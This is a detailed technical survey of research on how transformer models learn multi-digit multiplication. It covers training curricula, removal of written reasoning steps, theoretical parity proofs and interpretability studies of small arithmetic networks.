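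A related explanation uses sensitivity, the number of input digits that would each change a given output digit if altered alone. The digits of a sum have low sensitivity on average because long chains of carries are rare. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that multiplication is harder by this measure for a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to a single position, however the model encodes positions. Ordinary transformers mix information from many positions, so the theorem does not rule out direct multiplication for them, but it fits the finding that they learn addition more easily.

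Carries add a further difficulty. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained small models to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. Again, the models learned the lowest and highest digits first. Among the other digits, they first learned those that needed only a one-digit product with no carry, and then learned to produce carries. The loss on digits that had to add in a carry stayed flat until the models could compute carries, then began to fall. The last digits they learned were those that both received a carry and passed one on. Products such as 47,134 × 9 = 424,206, where carries run through several columns, remained hard. The attention heads covered only three neighbouring digits at a time, and such a chain needs at least four.

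### Why the loss stops falling

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. It can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though very different weights would be much better. The loss then levels off. Bai and colleagues think this happens to the middle digits. Their loss did not fall, even though they were by then the only remaining source of error and the training signal still reached them.

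Each digit of a product is the last digit of its column's sum, including the carry, so a sum that is off by 3 gives the same wrong digit as one that is off by 33. A network that learns to include one more partial product may get much closer to the correct sum without getting any closer to the correct digit, and so may gain little until it includes nearly all of them.

However, a flat curve does not prove that a model will never improve. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the plateau ended once the model had learned the missing skill. Bai and colleagues trained for 60 passes, which is fewer than 5 million examples counting repeats, so "never learned" applies only to runs of about that length on that data.

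### Whether larger models do better

Bai and colleagues conclude that scaling does not help, because their 12-layer model did no better than their two-layer one. They also cite MathGLM as a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that still plateaus at 95 percent. But MathGLM's developers trained it from scratch, and 95 percent is the highest in a series of rising scores. Among models trained on the same 50 million records, accuracy on five-digit numbers rose from 42 percent for the smallest to 90 percent for the largest.

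The GPT-2 results are less clear. Going from 12 to 24 layers raised four-digit accuracy from 29 to 76 percent, but going to 36 layers lowered it to 34 percent. Each model has only one score, so either size or an unlucky training run could have caused the drop. No GPT-2 model scored above 2 percent on five-digit numbers.

Training data had a larger effect than model size. The smallest MathGLM, with 15 layers and 10 million parameters, got more than twice as many four-digit products right as GPT-2 Large. Extra data also helped the larger MathGLM models more than the smaller ones. Scale does help, but apparently only when the training data is adequate.

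GPT-2 Small reached 29 percent, while Bai and colleagues' model of the same depth reached 1 percent. GPT-2 Small was trained on ten times as many multiplication problems and had already learned from general text. No experiment here separates the effects of these two advantages, so it is hard to say why GPT-2 Small did better.

### What easier problems add

Neither pretraining nor a huge dataset turns out to be necessary. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights on 300,000 problems, with no written steps. They drew the length of each factor at random, so the data mixed easy and hard problems. They also tried two changes to the format. One was to pad numbers with zeros to a fixed length, so that 1001 became 01001 and each digit always stood in the same place. The other was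 to write the product with its lowest digit first. With factors of up to five digits, the results were:

| Format | 4×4 digits | 5×5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8% | 1% |
| Padded | 73% | 59% |
| Product reversed | 28% | 2% |
| Padded, product reversed | 100% | 100% |

With both changes and training factors of up to 15 digits, the model was almost perfect on problems up to 12×12 digits and scored 84 percent at 15×15. Only about 1,300 of its training problems had two 12-digit factors, out of nearly 10^24 possible pairs. But when Shen and colleagues allowed factors of up to 20 digits without changing the amount of data, accuracy on 5×5 digits fell to 2 percent.

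This is puzzling because the GPT-2 models and those of Bai and colleagues also wrote the lowest digit first, and their factors all had the same length. The most likely explanation is that their training sets contained no shorter numbers. Shen and colleagues tested how much easy problems matter, using padded, reversed data with factors of up to ten digits. When they removed all one-digit factors, accuracy on 4×4 digits fell from 100 percent to 0, and accuracy on two-digit numbers was only 63 percent. With one-digit factors at a fifth of their normal weight, accuracy was still 97 percent on 5×5 digits but only 1 percent on 6×6. Their models also trained for much longer, on about 90 million examples counting repeats, so easy problems may not explain the whole difference in results.

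Easy problems help more when the model can connect them to hard ones. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues reversed the products but did not pad the numbers, a setup that had given 2 percent accuracy on 5×5-digit problems. Replacing the second factor with its last digit in a third of the training problems raised accuracy to 17 percent. When they instead kept the full second factor in those problems and added a new symbol meaning "multiply by the last digit only", accuracy reached 98 percent. The answer to such a problem is the first row of a long multiplication, so the model had practised one of the steps as a separate task, although it never wrote any steps before an answer.

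Qiu and colleagues used similar remedies (reversed answers, more layers and more easy examples) to get a tiny transformer above 99.9 percent accuracy on five-digit multiplication. But in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), models without a scratchpad could not multiply reliably even on problems like those in their training data, whichever of three ways of marking positions they used.

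### The argument that models only match patterns

Dziri and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2023, before most of these results appeared. They argued that transformers match pieces of a multi-step problem to pieces they have seen in training, rather than working through the steps. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems, most of the possible ones up to 3×3 and 4×2 digits. It did almost perfectly on held-out problems of the same sizes and very badly on larger ones. Training for 60 passes over the data, at a cost of $50,000, did not improve its results on the larger problems. They also trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on 90 million problems up to 4×4 digits, and it failed even on 3×3.

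To test the matching hypothesis, Dziri and colleagues drew each multiplication as a graph of elementary steps. For every step, they checked whether the training data contained the same step with the same calculation leading up to it. Such matches were more common when the model's final answer was right. In a separate test, the model wrote out its steps for 4×2-digit problems, a size absent from training, and 82.3 percent of its correct answers came after written steps that contained at least one mistake. They took this as a sign that the model had memorised some answers.

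The correlation has more than one possible explanation. A model that had learned the right method imperfectly would also do better on calculations it had practised more often. Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that they could not afford to test larger datasets or longer training, and they invited others to try.

Shen and colleagues' results, published later that year, are difficult to explain by matching. Training included only about 1,300 of the nearly 10^24 pairs of 12-digit numbers, so the model could have seen only very small pieces of a new problem, and it still had to combine them correctly. GPT-2 Small failed on nine-digit numbers after direct training, but it later reached 99 percent accuracy without written steps when Deng and colleagues gradually removed the steps during training. The failures Dziri and colleagues observed were therefore not caused by a limit of the architecture.

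They had also argued on theoretical grounds that errors build up. If each of n independent steps fails with probability ε, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The formula is correct, but the drop is steep only if ε stays well above zero. With an error rate of 1 percent per token, only about 8 percent of the 246-token chains for nine-digit products would be correct. GPT-2 Small gets 100 percent of these products right with written steps, so its error rate per token must be tiny.

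Dziri and colleagues' finding about longer numbers has held up better. GPT-3 failed on problems larger than those it was trained on, even when they trained it with written steps, and Shen and colleagues tested multiplication only at lengths that appeared in training. Better position labels can help. According to *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, a model with labels showing which digits belong together trained on numbers of up to 40 digits times a two-digit number and could then handle 100 digits or more without a scratchpad. When both numbers were long, models got beyond their training lengths only with a scratchpad, and they did best when they also had labels of this kind.

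## Removing the written steps gradually during training

Written steps can help a model during training even if it never writes them afterwards. Implicit chain-of-thought training uses examples with written steps to teach a model to answer directly. Nye and colleagues tried this early on with addition, switching abruptly from full steps to none, and found no clear benefit. Two later methods did much better with multiplication. One trains a network to reproduce the internal states of a model that writes its steps, and the other deletes the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time.

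### Copying the internal states of a model that writes steps

The 2023 method of Deng and colleagues is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. It uses three networks with the same number of layers: a teacher, a student and an emulator. The teacher learns to multiply with written steps in the usual way. As it writes, every layer produces a vector at every token. A 12-layer teacher that writes 47 tokens of steps therefore produces a grid of 12 × 47 vectors, known as its hidden states, which carry the intermediate results. Training the other two networks takes three phases:

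1. The student learns to answer from the question and a selection of the teacher's hidden states, without seeing the steps as text.
2. The emulator learns to predict the selected hidden states from the question alone. Its loss is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and the real vectors.
3. The emulator's predictions replace the teacher's states, and the emulator and student train together on questions and answers. The teacher drops out, and the pair may settle on a different method of calculation.

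The selection takes one vector per layer along a diagonal of the grid, from the start of the chain at the lowest layer to the end of the chain at the highest. The emulator can then begin with a state that reflects little of the calculation and build up, layer by layer, to one that reflects nearly all of it. On four-digit multiplication, this selection gave GPT-2 Small a validation accuracy of 100 percent. Taking all the vectors from a single layer gave 84.4 or 57.6 percent, depending on the layer. Taking them all from the first token gave 29.9 percent, about the same as training on answers alone, because that token only separates the question from the steps and the teacher has not yet written any results.

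The 12-layer GPT-2 Small solved 97 percent of the test problems with four-digit numbers but only 10 percent of those with five-digit numbers. The 24-layer GPT-2 Medium solved 96 percent of both, compared with 2 percent of the five-digit problems when it was trained to answer directly. It ran at about 70 percent of the speed of a model that answers directly, because the emulator takes extra time. On five-digit problems, a model that writes its steps runs at 14 percent of the direct model's speed.

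Deng and colleagues suggested that the method may need enough layers for the intermediate calculations. But the comparison does not isolate depth, because GPT-2 Medium also has longer vectors, with 1,024 numbers instead of 768. The number of layers also determines how many vectors the teacher passes to the student. A chain for a five-digit problem has about 75 tokens. If the selected vectors are evenly spaced, a 24-layer teacher supplies one for every three tokens, but a 12-layer teacher supplies only one for every seven. The smaller student may have failed because it had too few vectors to learn from. The same 12-layer model learned to multiply five-digit numbers with 95 percent accuracy under the second method, which supports this explanation.

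### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

In 2024, Deng and colleagues replaced the three networks with one. Their method, stepwise internalization, starts with a model that writes all its steps, then shortens the steps in the training examples until only the answer is left.

Let x be the question, y the answer and z_1, …, z_m the tokens of the written steps. The model first learns to write everything by minimising

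−log P(z_1, …, z_m, y | x)

At training step t, the method deletes the first s(t) tokens of the chain, so the loss becomes

−log P(z_(s(t)+1), …, z_m, y | x)

Once s(t) reaches m, the model trains on the answer alone. The number of deleted tokens grows at a steady rate:

s(t) = ⌊Δ × t / T⌋

Here T is the number of training steps in one pass through the data, and Δ is the number of tokens deleted per pass. For multiplication, Δ was 8, so removing the 246-token chain for a nine-digit problem takes about 31 passes. With 808,000 training problems, that is about 25 million examples, counting repeats.

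Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with 12 × 34, deleting one token per stage. All numbers have their lowest digit first, so the question becomes `21 × 43`, the steps 48 + 360 become `84 + 063`, and the answer 408 becomes `804`.

| Stage | Steps in the training example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `84 + 063` | `804` |
| 1 | `4 + 063` | `804` |
| 2 | `+ 063` | `804` |
| 3 | `063` | `804` |
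| 4 | `63` | `804` |
| 5 | `3` | `804` |
| 6 | none | `804` |

At stage 0, the model can read both rows from the text and only has to add them. By stage 2, the 48 is gone, so the model has to work out 12 × 4 internally, but it can still read the 360. The next stages remove the 360 one digit at a time. At stage 6, the model sees the same kind of example as a model trained directly, but it starts from weights that already solve nearly the whole problem.

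### What keeps the training stable

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which causes a problem for AdamW, the optimizer that adjusts the weights. AdamW scales its adjustments using a running record of recent gradients, and after a deletion, those gradients come from the previous task. The method therefore clears the record each time it removes another token.

The loss also jumps, because the model has not trained on the shorter chain. To soften the change, Deng and colleagues use removal smoothing, which deletes a random number o of extra tokens, with probability proportional to e^(−λo). With λ = 4, the method deletes at least one extra token about 2 percent of the time. When training removes eight tokens per pass, each stage lasts about 101,000 examples, so the model sees roughly 1,800 examples with a shorter chain before the next stage begins.

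Even with both measures, accuracy on seven-digit problems fell to zero at one point before it recovered. Deng and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Change | Effect on seven-digit multiplication |
|---|---|
| No removal smoothing | Accuracy falls to zero after about 50 deleted tokens and does not recover |
| No optimizer reset | Accuracy falls to zero after about 100 deleted tokens and does not recover |
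| 16 tokens deleted per pass instead of 8 | Training does not converge |
| Tokens deleted from the end of the chain | Accuracy is much lower than with the full method |

The third row helps explain why Nye and colleagues' abrupt switch failed, since doubling the pace was enough to ruin the training here. To explain the last row, Deng and colleagues suspect that early steps are easier to absorb because the model can spread the work over all the positions of the question. Late steps depend on earlier ones, and the model can compute them only in the few positions between the end of the chain and the answer.

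Success also depends partly on luck. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The model learned to answer without written steps in one run and failed in the other.

### Results on longer numbers

Deng and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2 Small for each length. The last column compares each copy's speed with that of a model that writes its steps.

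| Digits | Tokens in the full chain | Direct training | Stepwise internalization | With written steps | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 46 | 29% | 100% | 100% | 6 times |
| 5×5 | 74 | 1% | 95% | 100% | 7 times |
| 7×7 | 148 | 0% | 95% | 100% | 8 times |
| 9×9 | 246 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 11 times |

The models in the third and fourth columns differ only in their training, so GPT-2 Small needed the written steps to learn the task from this data, but not to carry it out.

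The written steps were not necessary even for learning, since Shen and colleagues' model learned products of this length from answers alone, with a suitable format and some easier problems. The partly deleted chains may have helped in a similar way to those easier problems, by giving the model a series of tasks, each only slightly harder than those it could already do.

The result also shows that a network does not need one layer for each step it would have written. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, far fewer than the steps in a nine-digit multiplication, but it can do much of that work in parallel. Bai and colleagues used the same method to train the two-layer network that multiplies four-digit numbers, then traced its inner workings.

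### The failure on eleven digits

GPT-2 Small could not learn to multiply 11-digit numbers without any written steps. Its accuracy eventually fell to zero as training removed more of them. Partway through the removal, it still got more than 70 percent of products right and ran four times as fast as with the full chain. Deng and colleagues also tried a layout for the steps that adds the rows in pairs instead of keeping a running total. With this layout, accuracy was 95 percent on nine-digit numbers, but training also failed on 11-digit numbers.

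They attribute such failures to the model's limited capacity, but the 12 layers can't be the obstacle, since Shen and colleagues' model of about the same size could multiply 12-digit numbers. The training schedule is another possible cause. For two N-digit numbers, the chain has 3N² + N − 6 tokens, a formula that matches all four lengths in the table. It gives 368 tokens for 11 digits, about 50% more than for nine. Removing eight tokens per pass would take 46 passes, and every additional deletion is another chance for accuracy to collapse. Deng and colleagues also stopped each run after 24 hours or 200 passes. A slower schedule, more time or a different seed might have succeeded.

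The 99 percent accuracy on nine-digit numbers is also weak evidence of how the model would do on longer ones. It had trained only on nine-digit numbers, so it may have learned a method that works only at that length. The results cover four fixed lengths, so they don't show that multiplication never needs written steps at any length.

### Word problems are harder to absorb than long products

Deng and colleagues also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in ordinary language. For the GPT-2 models, the table includes the results of the earlier distillation method:

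| Model | Direct training | Distillation | Stepwise internalization | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | not tested | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | not tested | 51% | 68% |

Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored higher without steps than GPT-4, which scored 44 percent when prompted to answer directly. Stepwise internalization closed about three-fifths of the gap between direct training and written steps for GPT-2 Small, but less than half for Mistral and hardly any for Phi-3.

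Chain length does not explain the difference from multiplication, since the written steps for these word problems have a median of about 20 tokens, less than a tenth of the chain for a nine-digit product. But every nine-digit multiplication follows the same procedure, with each intermediate digit in a fixed place. In a word problem, the model must decide which operations to perform, and two problems with equally long chains may have little else in common.

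The distillation experiments had a related difficulty with problems that can be solved in more than one way. A problem about 30 history books and 25 literature books has two valid first steps, 30 + 25 and 25 + 30, and the teacher's hidden states differ between them. An emulator that minimises squared error averages the two sets of states, and the result matches neither. When Deng and colleagues let the emulator choose among several possible states, GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy on word problems rose from 11.2 to 20.2 percent. Multiplication does not have this problem because the training format allows only one chain of steps for each question.

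### Why removing steps in stages can make learning possible

Theorists have studied this kind of training on a simpler task called k-parity. The model receives a string of n random bits and has to determine whether the number of ones among k of them is odd or even, without being told which k bits count. As with the middle digits of a product, partial progress brings little or no reward. A model that has found all but one of the relevant bits still does no better than guessing. If 16 of 30 bits count, there are about 145 million possible sets of relevant bits.

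Kim and Suzuki prove that training on the answers alone takes a very large number of updates. If the training examples also include the parities of smaller groups of bits, their simplified one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update. But the model then has to write those parities before it answers.

Two papers from 2026 prove that a model can learn to do without them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, analyse a one-layer transformer whose steps record the parity so far. Suppose the relevant bits are the second, fifth and ninth. The chain gives the second bit, then the parity of the second and fifth, then the parity of all three, which is the answer. Training proceeds as follows:

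1. With the full chain, the model learns to compute each step from the one before it and one new bit. To write the first step, it learns to look at the second bit.
2. The first step disappears. The model now has to produce the parity of the second and fifth bits directly, but it already looks at the second, so it only needs to find the fifth.
3. The next step disappears, and the model only needs to find the ninth bit.

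The model never has to find more than one bit at a time. Training on answers alone would require it to find all three before its performance improved. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final model is correct on every possible input, and that training time grows only polynomially with input length.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, arrange the steps as a tree. The model combines the relevant bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains. For 16 bits, the tree has levels of eight, four, two and one values. Their curriculum removes one level at a time, so it needs only log₂ k stages for k relevant bits, or four for 16. Each stage trains one layer to compute one level. They prove that a model with log₂ k layers learns the task with a single update per stage. The number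 of examples per stage grows only slightly faster than n².

In their experiment, a four-layer model learned in 2,000 training steps to find the parity of 16 out of 30 bits. Its loss jumped each time a level disappeared, then quickly returned to almost zero. By the end, it answered every validation problem correctly, and each layer attended almost exclusively to the two values it had to combine.

Both proofs rely on a lot of built-in help. Training changes only the attention weights, which determine which positions the model looks at, while a fixed function does the arithmetic. Tsilivis and colleagues supply a function that tells odd sums from even ones, so one layer is enough. Huang and colleagues' function can combine only two values, so each level of the tree needs another layer. They also fix in advance which layer works on which level, restrict attention to lower levels and round the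 weights to whole numbers after each update. They replace the deleted steps with filler tokens, which have no content but give the model extra positions to work in. GPT-2 Small had none of these aids when it learned to multiply, and its task included carries. The proofs identify a mechanism that could explain its success, but they do not show that GPT-2 Small used it.

### How much harder each hidden step makes learning

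*Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li et al., 2026) also studies parity but emphasises how much more training data is needed when steps are hidden. It analyses how a model learns an answer that depends on r inputs together, when no smaller group of them gives any information about it. For a simplified one-layer transformer with m tokens in its context, the number of examples needed grows as m^(2(r−1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Written steps keep r at 2, because each step combines only two earlier values. If one level of the tree of steps is removed without a replacement, r rises to 4. Doubling the length of the input then multiplies the required data by about 64 instead of 4.

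This is consistent with the two proofs of successful learning. Learning gets harder when a model has to relate an answer to many inputs at once. A curriculum can avoid this if, before each new deletion, the model already computes all or most of the previously deleted values internally. Success therefore depends mainly on whether the network keeps a usable version of each step after the text is removed.

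An experiment with 16-bit parity supports this. Li and colleagues replaced each hidden level with a special token whose vector was the same for every problem, so it could not hold any results. As they hid more levels, the model needed up to 314,000 training steps to reach 100 percent accuracy. They then added a term to the loss that rewarded the model if a small classifier could read the missing values from its hidden states. With this term, the model never needed more than 33,400 training steps. The term therefore sped up learning but was not necessary for it.

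The advantage carried over to larger models on logic puzzles with three to ten steps. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 100 percent of them with written steps and 77.9 percent when ordinary special tokens replaced the steps. It solved 95.0 percent when training also pushed the vectors of those tokens towards the model's own representations of the written steps. Like distillation, this approach keeps teaching the model the intermediate results after it stops writing them.

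### Iterated arithmetic without the intermediate values

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested iterated arithmetic, in which the model adds a series of numbers one at a time and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. With n = 7, for example, adding 3, 5 and 6 to a starting value of 0 gives 3, then 1, then 0. These running remainders are the written steps. The experiments used four-layer transformers and series of 15, 20 or 25 additions, with 30 random seeds for each setting.

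Models failed to learn when trained on answers alone, but succeeded reliably when they wrote every remainder. When training removed the steps one at a time from the left, many models stayed above 95 percent accuracy, while the rest fell to chance. Some one-layer models succeeded. The method also worked for sequences of reorderings of three objects, where the order of the reorderings matters. Fixed-depth circuits exist for all these tasks, so the results do not show that gradual removal would work on long sequences of reorderings of five objects, for which no such circuit is known.

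Tsilivis and colleagues compared models with 4, 10 and 25 layers and about the same total number of parameters on 25 additions modulo 7. Shallow, wide models succeeded more often, and those with 25 layers did poorly. Extra depth should have helped if the models had carried out their formerly written steps one after another across their layers, so this result fits the evidence from multiplication that models learn a more parallel method.

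Other tasks do seem to require depth. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions that chain together two, three or four facts, where each fact determines which one to look up next. Unlike additions, which can be grouped in any way, these lookups have to happen in order. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of facts, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially, although training with a curriculum reduced that amount.

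Models were also less likely to succeed when n was prime; 11 and 13 were harder than 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues note that a network can split addition modulo some numbers into smaller tasks. It can add modulo 12, for instance, by tracking the remainders modulo 4 and modulo 3, which together determine the result. Addition modulo 11 can't be split this way. The researchers prove that splitting the task lets a transformer use a narrower feed-forward network, and conjecture that it also makes the task easier to learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because addition modulo 16 can't be split this way either.

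The models that learned to do without steps were also less robust. Tsilivis and colleagues trained the models on series in which every number was equally likely, then tested them on series whose totals were skewed towards certain values. Models that wrote their steps did almost as well as before, but many of those that answered directly did much worse. In the runs they tracked, accuracy on the skewed series fell further as more steps disappeared, while accuracy on ordinary series stayed high. A model can therefore do well on ordinary series without having fully learned the procedure it previously wrote out.

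A model can learn without gradual removal, from a single mixture of examples with full, partial and no steps, provided each example indicates how long the output should be. The model can then answer directly or write out its steps on request. When it writes the full chain, it regains much of the accuracy that models trained by gradual removal lose on skewed series.

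## What is inside a model that multiplies directly, and other ways to train one

Gradually removing the written steps can leave a small network that gets every four-digit product right without writing any steps. Bai and colleagues examined the inside of such a network, which has two layers with four attention heads each, the smallest design for which the method worked. They compared it with a network of the same design that had trained on answers alone and got about 1 percent of products right.

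### Which factor digits affect which product digits

Place value determines which digits of a product each digit of a factor can affect. With digits numbered from the right, starting at 0, digit 2 of a factor can affect every digit of the product from digit 2 upward, through its partial products or through carries. It cannot affect digits 0 and 1, because all its partial products belong to column 2 or higher.

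Bai and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned this pattern by replacing one factor digit in a problem with a random one and measuring how much the network's score for each product digit changed. They used 1,000 problems for each pair of factor digit and product digit. In the working network, the changes followed the expected pattern. The failing network lacked some links between the low digits of the factors and the middle digits of the product, so it was computing the middle digits without some of the information they depend on.

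This test shows that a factor digit has an effect, but not what the network computes from it. The natural candidate is the running column sum, which determines both the digit to write and the carry to pass on. Bai and colleagues looked for it with a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds the results. If a probe can recover a quantity, the vector contains it in a form that later parts of the network can easily use.

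The probe used activations from the second layer, after attention but before the feed-forward network, at the positions from which the network predicts the answer digits. For columns 2 to 6, its estimates were much closer to the true running column sums in the working network than in the failing one. Attention had therefore gathered most of the necessary information by this point. The last feed-forward network could then turn a running sum such as 49 into the digit 9.

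### How two layers collect the partial products

In the product 8331 × 5015, the third digit from the right is 9, because that column sums to 18 and the carry into it is 1. The network reads both factors with the lowest digit first, as `1338*5105`, followed by separator symbols.

In the first layer, each head attends to just two digits at a time, one from each factor. The network stores the result at the position where the head did this. When it is about to write the third digit of the answer, two heads in the second layer look back at a few of these positions:

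| Position read by the second layer | Digits gathered there by the first layer | Partial products in the example | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_0, the first digit of the second factor to be read | a_2 and b_0 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 |
| b_2, the third digit of the second factor to be read | a_1 and b_1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 |
| b_2, the same position | a_0 and b_2 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 2 |
| c_0, the first digit of the answer | a_1 and b_0 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 |
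| c_0, the same position | a_0 and b_1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

The first three rows give the column sum of 18, and the last two give the 16 that produces the carry. The same two heads also read a separator, the most recent answer digit and the position of b_3. Bai and colleagues describe the pattern as a tree, with the answer digit at the root and the factor digits as leaves. They found similar trees for the other answer digits.

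The tree does not clearly include a_0·b_0, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the network may reuse digits it has already gathered for other products. This partial product matters little here because its carry is at most 8, which can change the carry into column 2 by at most 1.

Two layers are enough because the network computes the partial products in parallel and can do so before they are needed. The whole first factor comes before b_0 in the input, so the network can combine a_2 with b_0 when it reads b_0 and retrieve the result several tokens later. The first layer prepares the partial products at many positions, and the second collects the ones that belong together.

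If each head handles one pair of digits per position, this arrangement would eventually need more heads or more layers as the numbers get longer. The number of partial products grows with the square of the number of digits, while the number of positions grows only linearly.

The network also represents digits in a way that suits the task. An attention head produces a weighted sum of two digits' vectors, not their product, but this sum identifies the pair so that later parts of the network can use the product. In the final layer, the vectors for the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon, odd digits on the other and each digit directly across from the one that differs from it by 5. Six terms, mostly waves that repeat every two, five or ten digits, reproduce these vectors almost exactly. The failing network's vectors showed no obvious pattern.

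### Testing whether networks use this information

A probe can find information that a network never uses. To rule this out, researchers have to change the network's internal state and see whether its answer changes. Satariyan and colleagues did this with a six-layer network trained only on the answers to four-digit multiplications. The network writes the highest digit first, with a space between digits, so it predicts each digit from the position of the space before it.

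They paired problems whose sums in column 3 were the same or nearly the same, but whose carries into that column were 5 and 10. Partway through a forward pass, they replaced the vector at the space before that column's digit with the one from the paired problem. If the vector held the carry, the network should then output the digit that the other carry implies. It did so in 46 percent of cases when they replaced the vector after the third layer, 67 percent after the fourth and 84 percent after the fifth. From the third layer on, replacing the vector at any other position had almost no effect.

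The carry reached the position for column 4 less directly. It first appeared at the position used to predict the digit in column 5, which this network writes earlier and which depends on the same carry. From there, it began to reach the position for column 4. Because the paired problems had matching column sums, the experiment does not show whether the network stored the carry or the running column sum. Either would fit the results of Bai and colleagues, who found the running column sum at the corresponding positions in their network.

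Qiu and colleagues studied a one-layer network that multiplies a long number by a single digit and writes the lowest digit of the answer first. One of its three attention heads attends to the two digits to be multiplied, and another attends to the digits that determine the carry. The third attends mainly to answer digits already written, so the network uses its own answer as a limited scratchpad, which helps when a carry runs through several columns.

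Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these roles in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* by replacing each head's output with its average over the dataset. For simple digit products, disabling one head raised the loss from almost zero to 5.6, while disabling either of the others raised it to no more than 0.7. A different head mattered most for carries, and the remaining one mattered most for digits that both receive a carry and pass one on.

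All these networks were trained only on arithmetic. Satariyan and colleagues note that earlier studies of large pretrained models found rules of thumb for particular ranges of numbers and no dedicated mechanism for carries. A general-purpose model that gets a product right may therefore work quite differently from the arithmetic-only networks.

### A training signal for the running column sum

If the failing network lacked only the running column sum, teaching it to compute that sum should be enough. Bai and colleagues tested this by training the same two-layer design on answers alone but with an extra term in the loss. They attached a linear formula to each of two attention heads in the second layer. At every answer digit, the formula had to predict the running column sum from the head's output:

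total loss = answer loss + λ × the average of (predicted sum − true sum)²

The average covers both heads and all eight columns, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this change, the network multiplied four-digit numbers with 99 percent accuracy. It learned the digits from the outside in, finishing with column 5.

The extra term probably helped because, unlike the ordinary loss, it rewards partial progress. A predicted sum that is off by 33 has a squared error of 1,089, while one off by 3 has an error of 9. The network can reduce the extra loss each time it learns to include another partial product, even before it gets the digit right.

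The experiment shows that the architecture can do the task, even though ordinary training doesn't find the solution. The network that succeeds has the same two layers and four heads as the one that fails, and the added formulas serve only as a training signal. This conflicts with the UChicago Data Science Institute's summary of the research, which attributes the earlier failure partly to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results.

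Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the fix is specific to multiplication. Someone has to know the method in advance and calculate eight correct running column sums for each training problem. The network never receives a chain of thought, but it still receives intermediate results as numbers to predict internally. The fix would not help with a task whose useful intermediate results are unknown.

The repaired network also learned a slightly different method. Its attention tree is similar, but one head in the second layer attends to all the relevant digits at once, so a two-layer network can evidently multiply in more than one way.

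### Spaces, digit order and depth

Networks can also learn to multiply without intermediate results if the numbers are presented differently. Satariyan and colleagues found that adding a space between digits raised accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 1 to 89 percent. They trained on a million problems, padded the numbers with zeros and made sure problems with many carries were well represented. Most of the remaining mistakes were in the middle digits and off by exactly 1.

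They suggest that the spaces help because, without them, the vector at each answer digit must be used both to represent that digit and to predict the next one. A space has no digit to represent, so the vector at its position can be used for the prediction. But the spaces also give the network more positions for parallel computation and may make it easier to line up the columns. The experiment does not show which of these effects matter. Three runs with spaces reached 89, 80 and 78 percent, while the result without spaces comes from a single run.

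Digit order affects how much depth a network needs in practice. Qiu and colleagues compared networks of different depths on five-digit multiplication:

| Layers | Highest digit first | Lowest digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

A four-layer model that wrote the lowest digit first did better than a 12-layer model that used the usual order, because each pass can build on the digits already written. The two-layer model's low score does not prove that two layers are too few for five-digit numbers, since ordinary training may have missed a solution.

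Easy examples also mattered. In a separate comparison by Qiu and colleagues, a deeper network that wrote the lowest digit first scored only 8.7 percent, but 99.9 percent after they added more problems with a one-digit second factor. In their 2026 paper, they attribute the 99.9 percent to depth and digit order and don't mention the easy examples. The paper's scores for deeper networks, 79.1 and 99.9 percent, are identical to those of the earlier 12-layer networks, so the training probably included the easy examples in both cases.

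### Helping the network find each digit's place

To multiply correctly, a network must determine whether a digit stands for ones, tens or hundreds. Standard position labels count tokens from the start of the text, so the label of a digit in the second factor depends on the length of the first. Shen and colleagues solved this by padding all numbers with zeros to the same length.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, give the network this information directly. Their "Abacus embeddings" label each digit by its place within its own number. Every number is written with its lowest digit first, so all ones digits share one label and all tens digits share the next. During training, the labels count up from a random value between 1 and 100, which trains the network on labels it will need for longer numbers.

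Networks trained with these labels on factors of up to 15 digits multiplied almost perfectly across that range, without any padding. Those with a more general labelling method had trouble with the longest problems. McLeish and colleagues tested multiplication only with looped transformers that run four layers four times. The number of repetitions does not increase for larger factors, so this is a fixed-depth forward pass, equivalent to 16 layers. They did not try ordinary transformers because multiplication takes much more computing power to train than addition.

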